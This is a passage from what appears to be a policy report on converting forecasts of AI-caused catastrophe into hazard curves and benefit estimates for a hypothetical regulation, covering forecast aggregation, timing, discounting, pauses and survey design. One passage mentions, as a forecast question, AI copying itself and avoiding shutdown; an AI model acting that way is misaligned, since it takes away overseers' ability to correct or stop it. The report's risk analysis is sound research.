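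Forty-two people from communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI is invented. The essay then builds 5,000 simulated forecasts, drawing the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. The geometric mean of the odds across these forecasts corresponds to a 1.6 percent chance.

The result is so low because one low estimate can make the product very small, and no later estimate can raise it. For example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and the product stays there even if the sixth step is certain. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3 percent, and the essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world.

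Critics objected that 1.6 percent is the wrong figure for betting or calculating expected value. About 5 percent of the simulated forecasts put the risk at 50 percent or more, and those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the expected risk. The ordinary mean of the simulated forecasts is about 9.7 percent, six times as high as 1.6 percent.

Uncertainty about the six steps does not lower the mean either, because when the answers for each step are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The 18.7 percent figure is higher than the 9.7 percent figure apparently because the "average" answers used to calculate it were also geometric means of odds, which tend to exceed ordinary means when most answers are high.

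Another problem is that the random draws mix different people's answers. Someone pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about others, so keeping each person's answers together would preserve more of the very high forecasts. Taking the median for each date separately can likewise produce a curve that nobody on the panel believes.

The essay acknowledges that the mean and median are both higher than 1.6 percent, and its main claim is that the whole distribution matters more than any summary of it. This is right for deciding what to study, because if AI is either very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all, learning which is true is more useful than refining an average. But an agency that has to publish an expected benefit needs the mean, and most of the mean comes from the high-risk cases.

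### When a panel has two camps

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. All 11 concerned participants were experts in the field, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

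The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement, and so is noise after that much work. The two groups seem to hold different theories, which favors the arithmetic mean over the geometric mean if an agency pools their forecasts at all.

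The following table spreads each median evenly from mid-2023 to 2100 and applies the result to the hypothetical rule. The last column shows whether the benefit would cover a cost of $500 million a year for twenty years ($10 billion in total, also before discounting).

| Forecast used | Period probability | Benefit | Covers $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 5.6% | $54 billion | Yes |
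| Skeptics | 0.03% | $0.3 billion | No |
| Mean of the two | 2.8% | $27 billion | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.4% | $4.4 billion | No |

Whether the rule passes depends on which average is used, and neither average is close to either group's forecast. An official learns more from seeing each group's result separately. The official doesn't have to choose between the forecasts for a rule costing $5 million a year, because it passes on both, but does have to choose at $500 million a year, where the results differ.

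There is also no particular reason to weight the two groups equally. The institute recruited 11 people for each side because they disagreed, so the even split doesn't measure how common or how well supported each view is. An agency can instead calculate the weight at which the rule breaks even. If the rule costs $500 million a year, it passes when the concerned group's forecast gets more than about 18 percent of the weight.

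Averaging the forecasts also hides what the groups disagree about. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 percent for the concerned group and 90 percent for the skeptics. They differed on how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Dividing each group's catastrophe forecast by its arrival forecast implies a risk of catastrophe through 2100, once such AI arrives, of about 23 percent for the concerned group and 0.13 percent for the skeptics. Giving both groups the same AGI timeline would therefore remove almost none of the disagreement.

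Timing accounts for part of the disagreement. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major population decline and very low well-being. At constant rates, those forecasts imply probabilities of 1.0 and 0.7 percent for 2027 to 2046, which would suggest near-agreement about that period. But the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the millennium. An agency that converted the thousand-year forecasts without asking about timing would miss most of the dispute.

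New evidence is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between participants' forecasts.

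## How the chosen curve changes estimated benefits

Forecasters who agree on a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 can still disagree about when it would happen, and the timing can determine whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. In the running example, the hypothetical rule is worth $2.5 billion if the hazard rises steadily from zero, and $33.5 billion if advanced AI arrives soon and any catastrophe follows immediately.

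### Five curves with the same total

All five curves in the table give a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from 2027 through 2100. In the first, the hazard rate rises in a straight line from zero at the start of 2027, so only (20/74)², or 7 percent, of the cumulative hazard falls before 2047. The other four are the constant rate and three of the curves based on arrival dates.

| Hazard curve | Period probability | Benefit at 3% | Benefit at 7% |
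|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 0.4% | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| LEAP arrival dates, equal danger in every later year | 0.4% | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Constant | 1.4% | $10.2 billion | $7.3 billion |
| LEAP arrival dates, catastrophe in the year of arrival | 2.0% | $15.0 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Fast arrival spread evenly to 2046, catastrophe in the year of arrival | 4.5% | $33.5 billion | $23.8 billion |

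The fourth curve shows how the calculation works. It gives a 0.096 percent chance of catastrophe in each year from 2027 to 2039. Multiplying that by the $10 trillion loss and the 10 percent cut gives an expected benefit of $0.96 billion a year. From 2040 to 2046 the yearly chance is 0.114 percent, so the benefit is $1.14 billion a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, a dollar at the end of each of the first thirteen years is worth $10.63 today, and a dollar at the end of each of the next seven is worth $4.24. In billions of dollars, the total is:

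0.96 × 10.63 + 1.14 × 4.24 = 15.0

At 7 percent, the two factors are 8.36 and 2.24, and the total is 10.6. The arrival formula gives each year's chance as seen from 2027, so the calculation needs no separate survival term. The constant-rate curve needs one, which lowers its result at 3 percent from $10.3 billion to $10.2 billion.

The highest benefit in the table is 13 times the lowest at a 3 percent discount rate and 15 times the lowest at 7 percent. Switching between the two rates changes the estimated benefit for any one curve by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6.

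Suppose the rule costs $500 million a year for twenty years, which is $7.4 billion in present value at a 3 percent discount rate and $5.3 billion at 7 percent. At either rate, the rule's benefits exceed its costs under the last three curves but not the first two.

At a 3 percent discount rate, other curves with the same total risk could give almost any benefit between zero and $48.5 billion. The benefit is $48.5 billion if all the risk falls in 2027 and zero if it all falls after 2046. A hazard rate that doubles every five years through 2100 gives a benefit of $18 million, very close to the lower limit.

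The estimated benefit usually depends more on how much of the risk falls within the analysis period than on when in the period it falls. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit would be $38.4 billion if the fast curve's risk before 2047 all came in the first ten years, and $28.6 billion if it all came in the last ten. At 7 percent the gap would be wider, with benefits of $31.6 billion and $16.1 billion.

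The discount rate also affects a rule's costs, which can matter if the main cost is slower economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the gains from transformative AI against an extinction risk that builds up gradually. A higher discount rate gives less weight to both the later risk and the later gains. An agency analyzing a rule to slow AI would therefore be wrong to assume that a 7 percent rate always lowers the rule's estimated net benefits.

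The size of the loss can matter as much as the curve. In *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, counting everyone in the world at the American value per life raises the value of a 1 percent cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from $8.4 billion to $217 billion. An agency can see and explain that choice, but the choice of curve may be hidden in a single line of a spreadsheet.

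### A longer period, a later start or fading protection

The next table changes only the length of the analysis period. All the figures use a 3 percent discount rate.

| Hazard curve | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from zero | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Constant | $5.9 billion | $10.2 billion | $13.5 billion | $20.2 billion |
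| LEAP arrival dates, no lag | $8.2 billion | $15.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Fast arrival, no lag | $19.2 billion | $33.5 billion | $33.9 billion | $34.8 billion |

The choice of curve matters less as the analysis period gets longer. The fast curve gives about 25 times the benefit of the rising curve over ten years, but only 2.6 times over 74 years. Over 74 years, the analysis includes the full 5 percent risk in every case, so the results differ only because of discounting.

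Even a 74-year analysis depends on the choice of curve. It also assumes that the rule will still work in 2100, which is harder to defend than any of the curves. If the hazard rises from zero, 74 years of costs at $500 million a year come to $14.8 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, slightly more than the $13.3 billion benefit.

The following figures again use an analysis period of 2027 to 2046. In the third column, the rule takes effect at the start of 2031, the fifth year of that period. In the last column, the rule starts on time, but its 10 percent cut shrinks by half every five years, perhaps because developers find ways around it.

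| Hazard curve | Original rule | Starts in 2031 | Protection fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from zero | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Constant | $10.2 billion | $7.7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| LEAP arrival dates, no lag | $15.0 billion | $11.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Fast arrival, no lag | $33.5 billion | $25.1 billion | $13.6 billion |

If the hazard rises from zero, a late start reduces the estimated benefit only slightly, because the first four years carry little risk. Fading protection reduces the benefit most under that curve, because most of the protection is gone by the time the hazard is high. If the rule still costs $500 million a year, fading also changes the decision for the constant and LEAP curves, leaving only the fast curve with a benefit above the $7.4 billion cost.

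An agency can make a late rule look better than an early one by counting twenty years of benefits from the date each rule takes effect. On the rising curve, a rule that starts in 2031 then has an estimated benefit of $3.2 billion over 2031 to 2050, compared with $2.5 billion for an identical rule that starts in 2027. The late rule's estimate is higher only because its period drops 2027 to 2030, when the risk is low, and adds 2047 to 2050, when it is higher. Agencies should therefore compare rules over the same calendar years.

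In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long protection lasts. In one of his examples, a law restricting AI compute lasts five years before a new government overturns it. He thinks few actions will protect people for more than about fifty years, partly because politics and technology change and partly because someone else would probably have taken the same action later.

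He leaves open how to measure persistence in the second case. Suppose a ten-year rule takes effect in 2027, and that without it another government would have adopted an identical rule in 2031. If the early rule prevents the later one, it adds protection from 2027 through 2030 but removes it from 2037 through 2040. On the rising curve, at 3 percent, the added protection is worth $0.14 billion and the lost protection is worth $0.62 billion. An agency that credited the early rule with ten full years of protection would recommend it despite the net loss.

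### When the period reverses the ranking of two rules

Suppose an agency is choosing between two rules that each cut the hazard by 10 percent. Rule A takes effect at once and expires after ten years. Rule B takes effect in 2037, after ten years of preparation, and never expires.

With a constant hazard and a 3 percent discount rate, Rule A is worth $5.9 billion. Rule B is worth $4.4 billion if the analysis ends in 2046 and $7.6 billion if it ends in 2056. Extending the analysis by ten years therefore reverses the ranking. At 7 percent, Rule B matches Rule A only if the agency counts benefits to 2100.

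The length of the period matters less on other curves. If the hazard rises from zero, Rule B already has larger benefits than Rule A in a twenty-year analysis at 3 percent, $1.8 billion compared with $0.8 billion. On the fast curve, Rule A has larger benefits at 3 percent however long the period is. If the agency counts benefits through 2100, Rule A's are $19.2 billion and Rule B's are $15.6 billion. Although slightly more than half of the danger on that curve comes after Rule B takes effect, discounting makes those later benefits count for less.

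The ranking also reverses in the estimates based on the 2022 forecasting tournament. Through 2050, the XPT post values a 1 percent cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe at $8.4 billion and the same cut in the risk of extinction from AI at $3.4 billion. Through 2100, the catastrophe figure is $5.9 billion and the extinction figure is $10.5 billion. The superforecasters expected most of the extinction risk to come after 2050, so an estimate that stops there leaves most of it out. The reversal remains even when the deaths are spread over the years.

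### Preventing a catastrophe or postponing it

Any analysis with a cutoff date can count a delayed loss as a prevented one. Suppose a rule moves a 1 percent chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe from the end of 2040 to the end of 2050. An analysis that ends in 2046 would count the removal of the 2040 loss as a benefit but omit the 2050 loss.

| Discount rate | Benefit the agency would report | Benefit with the 2050 loss included |
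|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $0 |
| 3% | $66.1 billion | $16.9 billion |
| 7% | $38.8 billion | $19.1 billion |

The agency would overstate the benefit almost fourfold at a 3 percent discount rate and twofold at 7 percent. Some benefit remains after the correction because a later loss counts for less today, and the corrected figure is larger at the higher rate for the same reason. Fixing the loss at $10 trillion leaves out one advantage of delay, the ten more years lived by people who would have died in 2040. An agency can count those years as a separate benefit, but it shouldn't report them as a prevented catastrophe.

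To avoid the error, the agency can track postponed losses past the end of the period. It can also report how much the rule lowers the cumulative probability through 2100. In this example, that reduction is zero.

The cutoff can also make a beneficial change look harmful. Suppose AI will pass through a dangerous phase from 2041 to 2060, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If faster progress made the phase run from 2036 to 2050 instead, the total hazard would fall from 2 to 1.5 percent, but the part before the cutoff at the start of 2047 would rise from 0.6 to 1.1 percent.

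### Which rules only postpone

The distinction between state hazard, which builds up with time spent at a given capability level, and step hazard, which comes from each advance, helps identify rules that only postpone. Gan writes the cumulative hazard, for a path with no pauses and no new safety knowledge, as:

H = ∫ h(F) × τ(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, τ(F) is the time spent per unit of capability gained, and k(F) is the step hazard. The speed of progress affects only the first integral. Slower progress increases the total state hazard because more time is spent at each capability level. It delays the step hazard without changing its total.

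| Rule | State hazard | Step hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Slows progress, and nobody learns to make AI safer | Increases | Same total, but later |
| Slows progress, and researchers use the time to make AI safer | Depends on how fast they learn | Decreases |
| Requires effective safeguards at every capability level | Decreases | Decreases |
| Stops progress permanently | Continues at the present level | Avoided |

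*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes step hazard as a sequence of experiments, each with some chance of catastrophe. If faster or slower progress changes only when the experiments happen, the chance that one of them ends in catastrophe stays the same. A rule lowers that chance only if it makes an experiment safer or stops it from ever taking place.

Delaying AI development can even increase the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Limiting the compute used for AI research extends this to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the systems are most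 dangerous.

The result is very different if safety research works. Gan considers a twelve-month pause at the start, with the computing power from capability research moved to safety research. If his assumptions about how much researchers learn hold, and companies then follow the original development path a year late, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent rather than only delaying it.

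In Gan's test, one more month of delay is worthwhile if the proportion of later hazard that a month's research removes, multiplied by the hazard still to come, exceeds the state hazard of waiting. At the start of his scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 0.119 of cumulative hazard and waiting adds 0.002. After almost 16 months, waiting adds more hazard than the research removes, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead. An agency that wants to count prevention as a benefit of a pause needs an estimate of both quantities, and the date of the pause matters as much as its length.

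In one unusual case, a pause can lower the risk even if researchers learn nothing during it. If companies keep adding chips during the pause, they pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster once it ends. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. This assumes that step hazard does not grow when the steps come faster. Gan acknowledges that a rapid catch-up could add risk, a common objection to pauses.

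Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further and argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk over all time. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving through the dangerous levels faster leaves less time for a catastrophe. They point out that a world returned to 1924 would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high.

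Their argument is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safer. AI could then get ahead of the technologies that protect people from it. The 2024 version includes a case where safety improves at a fixed pace regardless of other technology, and faster progress makes an eventual catastrophe certain. This is close to what supporters of an AI slowdown fear. A regulator deciding on a rule for AI should therefore ask whether defenses would keep up, rather than rely on the general result.

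McAleese adds that delaying AI leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as asteroid strikes, that a superintelligence might be able to prevent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural dangers have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, so ten years of delay would add at most about 0.001 percentage points to the risk. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could add much more.

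### Why pessimism can lower the value of reducing risk

In the running example, the rule's benefit is almost proportional to the risk. Philosophers who study human extinction have reached a quite different result with a model proposed by Toby Ord. In his model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is:

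V = v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999. Suppose the risk per century is r, a century is worth v, and an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The action raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, and surviving is worth v/r, so the action is worth f × v, regardless of r. Halving a 20 percent risk this century is therefore worth as much as halving a 2 percent risk. When the risk is higher, the action removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter.

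Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that assuming a higher risk lowers the value of safety work if later centuries are better than this one. If each century is better than the last by an amount equal to the present century's value, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth half of the present century when the risk is 20 percent per century, and 50 times the present century when it is 0.2 percent. Protecting later centuries too doesn't help the pessimist much. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of the present one. Thorstad argues that a pessimist can best defend a very high value by assuming a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. He doubts there is good evidence for this assumption.

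This result mostly does not apply to a twenty-year analysis, because the agency sets the loss at $10 trillion in advance, regardless of how dangerous the following centuries are. Doubling a small hazard therefore nearly doubles the benefit.

A limited version applies when the risk within the period is very high. A small fractional cut, f, in the hazard lowers the cumulative probability by about f × H × exp(−H), which rises with H at first and then falls. For a 10 percent cut, the reduction is largest, at 3.9 percentage points, when the cumulative probability is about 65 percent. At 95 percent, the reduction is only 1.7 points, because a world that avoids one catastrophe will probably suffer another. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe should therefore value a rule that cuts the hazard slightly less than someone who thinks the odds are even would value the same rule.

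With discounting, the remaining philosophical dispute about extinction risk has little effect on estimated benefits. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that a constant extinction risk might be far below 0.1 percent a year, perhaps by a factor of ten. Without discounting, that difference raises humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 10,000. With a 3 percent discount rate, a benefit of one dollar a year for as long as humanity survives is worth about $32 at the higher risk and $33 at the lower. An agency therefore does not need to settle the dispute unless it adopts a discount rate close to zero.

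### What Rethink Priorities' model adds

Muñoz Morán extends the model that Ord, Tom Adamczewski and Thorstad developed. He measures time in years instead of centuries, lets risk vary over time in any way, and lets protection last for any length of time. The expected value of the future is the sum, over all years, of each year's value times the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The value of an action is the change it makes to that sum.

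In the worked example, the extinction risk is 0.2229 percent a year for a century, a cumulative risk of 20 percent, and 0.01 percent a year after that. An action halves the risk for the first five years. If every year has the same value and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest, the expected future is 5,116.5 years without the action and 5,145.2 years with it. The action is therefore worth about 28.6 years of the present world.

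Only about 0.1 of those 28.6 years falls within the first twenty years. The rest comes from the small increase in the chance that humanity survives into the following millennia. A regulatory analysis would measure the benefit of the same action by multiplying a fixed loss by the 0.55-percentage-point reduction in the chance of extinction over the first five years. The level of risk after 2100 determines most of the 28.6-year estimate but doesn't affect the regulatory one.

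Muñoz Morán compares risk curves by valuing a cut of one ten-thousandth in the risk, lasting five years. If every year has the same value, the cut is worth 0.0005 years under a constant risk and 0.0089 years under a time of perils, about 18 times as much. Adding a second dangerous period reduces the latter figure to 0.0073. If the value of each century also grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity settled other planets, the time-of-perils figure rises by a factor of about six million. None of these ratios is suitable for adjusting a twenty-year benefit estimate, because they reflect what humanity might gain over thousands of years. Muñoz Morán also warns that there is very little data to fit such a detailed model.

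His method is more useful to an agency than his results. Calculating the outcome year by year, with and without the rule, gives the right answer for any hazard curve and any pattern of fading. It also avoids the small overstatement in the simpler benefit formula, and it shows postponed catastrophes if the calculation continues past the end of the analysis period.

### Why catastrophes cannot always be valued one at a time

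The analysis so far has considered only the rule. But governments also spend money to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters, and Martin and Pindyck show that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on the others.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would cut consumption in half. The benefit of prevention is measured by willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption that society would give up. If only one catastrophe existed, society would give up 33 percent to prevent it. With both present, it would give up 40 percent to prevent just one, because people who may already have lost half their consumption value what is left more highly. To prevent both, it would give up 60 percent rather than the sum of 80 percent, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

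This can make an ordinary cost-benefit test give the wrong answer. Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes on its own, since society would give up 40 percent for it. But after paying for one, society would give up only a third of its remaining consumption for the other, which is less than the cost, so it does best by preventing exactly one. In a case with three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that society should prevent the two less serious ones and accept the most serious, even though the benefit of preventing each exceeds its cost.

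None of this depends on the far future, so it could apply to a twenty-year analysis, but it matters only when the costs are large. The ordinary test works for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there are not too many of them. A rule that costs $500 million a year is easily small enough in an economy that produces about $30 trillion. A ban on advanced AI might be too large if it cost several percent of economic output every year.

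The size of the catastrophe matters even for a low-cost rule. The benefit formula gives the same weight to a dollar lost in a catastrophe as to any other dollar. In Martin and Pindyck's example, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. An agency that expects a catastrophe to impoverish the survivors could reasonably use a loss larger than the direct damage. This adjustment would raise the estimate for every hazard curve by the same proportion, so the fast curve would still give 13 times the benefit of the rising one.

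## Asking better questions and reporting the uncertainty

Much of the difficulty with hazard curves comes from using forecasts collected for another purpose. An agency that commissions its own survey can ask directly about 2027 to 2046.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2031, 0.8 percent by the end of 2036 and 1.8 percent by the end of 2046. If the risk is spread evenly within each interval, the hypothetical rule is worth $12.9 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. It would be worth $14.2 billion if all the risk in each interval fell in its first year, and $11.7 billion if it all fell in the last. By comparison, a single 5 percent forecast for 2100 is consistent with any benefit from zero to $48.5 billion.

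### Forecasts drawn as curves

In September 2020, eight people in an online forecasting thread each gave a probability distribution for when an existential catastrophe would occur, meaning human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They assigned probabilities to ranges of years and put the remainder after 2120 or on "never." The average of their distributions gives a 19.3 percent chance of catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the riskiest year.

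An analyst can read the probability for any twenty-year period from such a curve. But the participants had no special source of information about timing. Several multiplied their own forecast for AGI's arrival by their probability that AGI would turn out badly, often 50 percent, which is the same as using the arrival formula. One said their confidence was low, especially about dates. Another had estimated that the risk in the 2030s was about seven times the risk in the 2090s, but doubted that the evidence supported such a large ratio.

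Participants also disagreed about which event should set the date of the catastrophe. One used the moment when nobody could stop it rather than the last death. An agency would have to specify the event in its question, and would need a much larger and less self-selected group.

### A study that asked for annual risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on how large language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Respondents estimated the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, so their answers were already annual figures. They then answered again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and under assumptions about safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting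 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians.

| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

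The last two rows imply that the safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk. An agency needs such an estimate for r, the share of the hazard that its rule removes, and few other surveys provide one. But this estimate covers several measures together, so the agency couldn't attribute the whole reduction to a rule on DNA orders alone.

The answers also allow a consistency check, because a person's overall forecast should be the average of their forecasts with and without the capability, weighted by the chance of each. If the risk is 1.5 percent with the capability and 0.3 percent overall, the chance of the capability can be at most 20 percent, even if the risk without it is zero. Medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, but the figures fit the experts' timelines, since most of them expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030.

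By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on the test. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the forecast for 2028 should rise to about 1.5 percent.

A later survey found no such rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in August 2025 or later. Their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, although the question now also included outbreaks with $1 trillion in damage and fewer deaths. The respondents were different, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A capability probably also seems more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has followed. An agency that plans to raise its hazard rate when AI passes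 some test should survey people again at that point, because the earlier conditional forecasts may not hold.

The later survey accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of those who also had AI models. The difference was not statistically significant. After 65 of the forecasters learned this and saw one another's answers, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

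Forecasters also estimated the risk of the outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI helped more. Their median was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the other group succeeded, and 1.3 percent if half of the AI group succeeded. Linking the hazard to an experiment that someone can repeat every year is more useful than linking it to compute.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches annual figures differently, by combining historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of similar events. In its scenario, AI helps with attack plans and raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths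 per epidemic. This is roughly a sevenfold increase in the annual chance, compared with fivefold in the survey. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, since both estimates rely on expert judgment.

### A draft set of questions

An agency's survey should first define the event so that it matches the loss in the benefit formula. For the running example, it could be a catastrophe caused by AI that costs US residents at least $10 trillion, counting deaths at $13 million each, and dated from the point at which people could no longer prevent it. Respondents would then answer these questions:

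1. Assume that the federal government adopts no new rule against such a catastrophe. What is the chance that it happens between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031? By the end of 2036? By the end of 2046?
2. What is the chance that AI reaches the stated capability level by the end of 2031?
3. What are your answers to question 1 if AI reaches that level by then, and if it does not?
4. By what proportion would the proposed rule lower the chance of catastrophe?
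5. If the catastrophe happens, how large do you expect the loss to be?

The assumption in question 1 removes the need to correct the forecast for the rule's own effect. Question 4 asks for a proportion because people answer in round numbers. Someone who gives a 2 percent chance without the rule is unlikely to write 1.8 percent with it, even if they believe the rule would remove a tenth of the risk. Question 5 is needed because a $10 trillion threshold doesn't specify how far the loss would exceed that amount.

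The agency could set the capability level using LEAP's definition of AGI or a test result that anyone can verify. A test result is easier to settle, but as the virology example shows, AI may pass the test without changing anyone's view of the danger.

The next table applies the consistency check to one imaginary respondent, who gives a 40 percent chance that AI reaches the level by the end of 2031.

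| | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI reaches the level | 0.35% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| If it does not | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Weighted average | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Direct answer to question 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The answers agree for 2031 and 2036 but not for 2046. Raising the chance of the capability from 40 to 75 percent would produce the 2.5 percent, but the answers for 2031 and 2036 would then disagree. The survey should show respondents this discrepancy and let them decide which answer to change. The agency has to do this before it pools the answers, because taking medians can hide or create such discrepancies.

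The agency could add a question about 2100. It would not need the answer for the benefit formula, but could use it to check whether its respondents are more worried than the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

### How well people judge small annual chances

A direct question solves the timing problem, but people must still be able to tell a chance of one in 300 from one in 3,000. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

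People usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans. Surveys ask people to think about such probabilities, so survey answers may well be too high. The large effect of wording on the public's extinction forecasts is consistent with this.

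The outbreak forecasts show how much informed people can differ on an annual figure. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing probably came from better information, and some from reluctance to stand apart. An agency should report the answers from both before and after discussion.

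Very low answers need a further check. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument is much more likely to be flawed than the probability it yields, the result is suspect. Suppose an expert's reasoning implies a hazard of one in 10 million a year, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is wrong and the hazard is really 1 percent a year. The overall hazard is then about one in 100,000 a year, or 100 times the expert's figure. High estimates are less sensitive to this problem. If an expert gives 10 percent, but there is an even chance that the reasoning is wrong and the risk is really zero, the estimate falls only by half, to 5 percent.

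Respondents could answer both as a percentage and as "1 in X," and see each answer converted to the other form before confirming it. This would catch slips and accidental zeros, although it would not show which of two sincere answers is closer to the truth.

### What the record over short horizons shows

Forecasts through 2031 have one large advantage over forecasts through 2100 because researchers have checked the accuracy of some forecasts of the shorter length. On the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.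 There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This gives an agency reason to pool answers and to be suspicious of any respondent who expects a sharp break from trend without explaining why. Success on such questions still does not prove skill at forecasting rare events.

An agency also cannot correct the answers by assuming that forecasters always underestimate AI. They underestimated its progress on benchmarks but overestimated how much it would help novices in Active Site's laboratory. The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 27 percent, about five times the actual rate. The virologists' median of 40 percent was further off than the superforecasters' 16 percent, although the groups were small. Tournament participants were also too optimistic about green technology, expecting the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power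 to fall much faster than it did.

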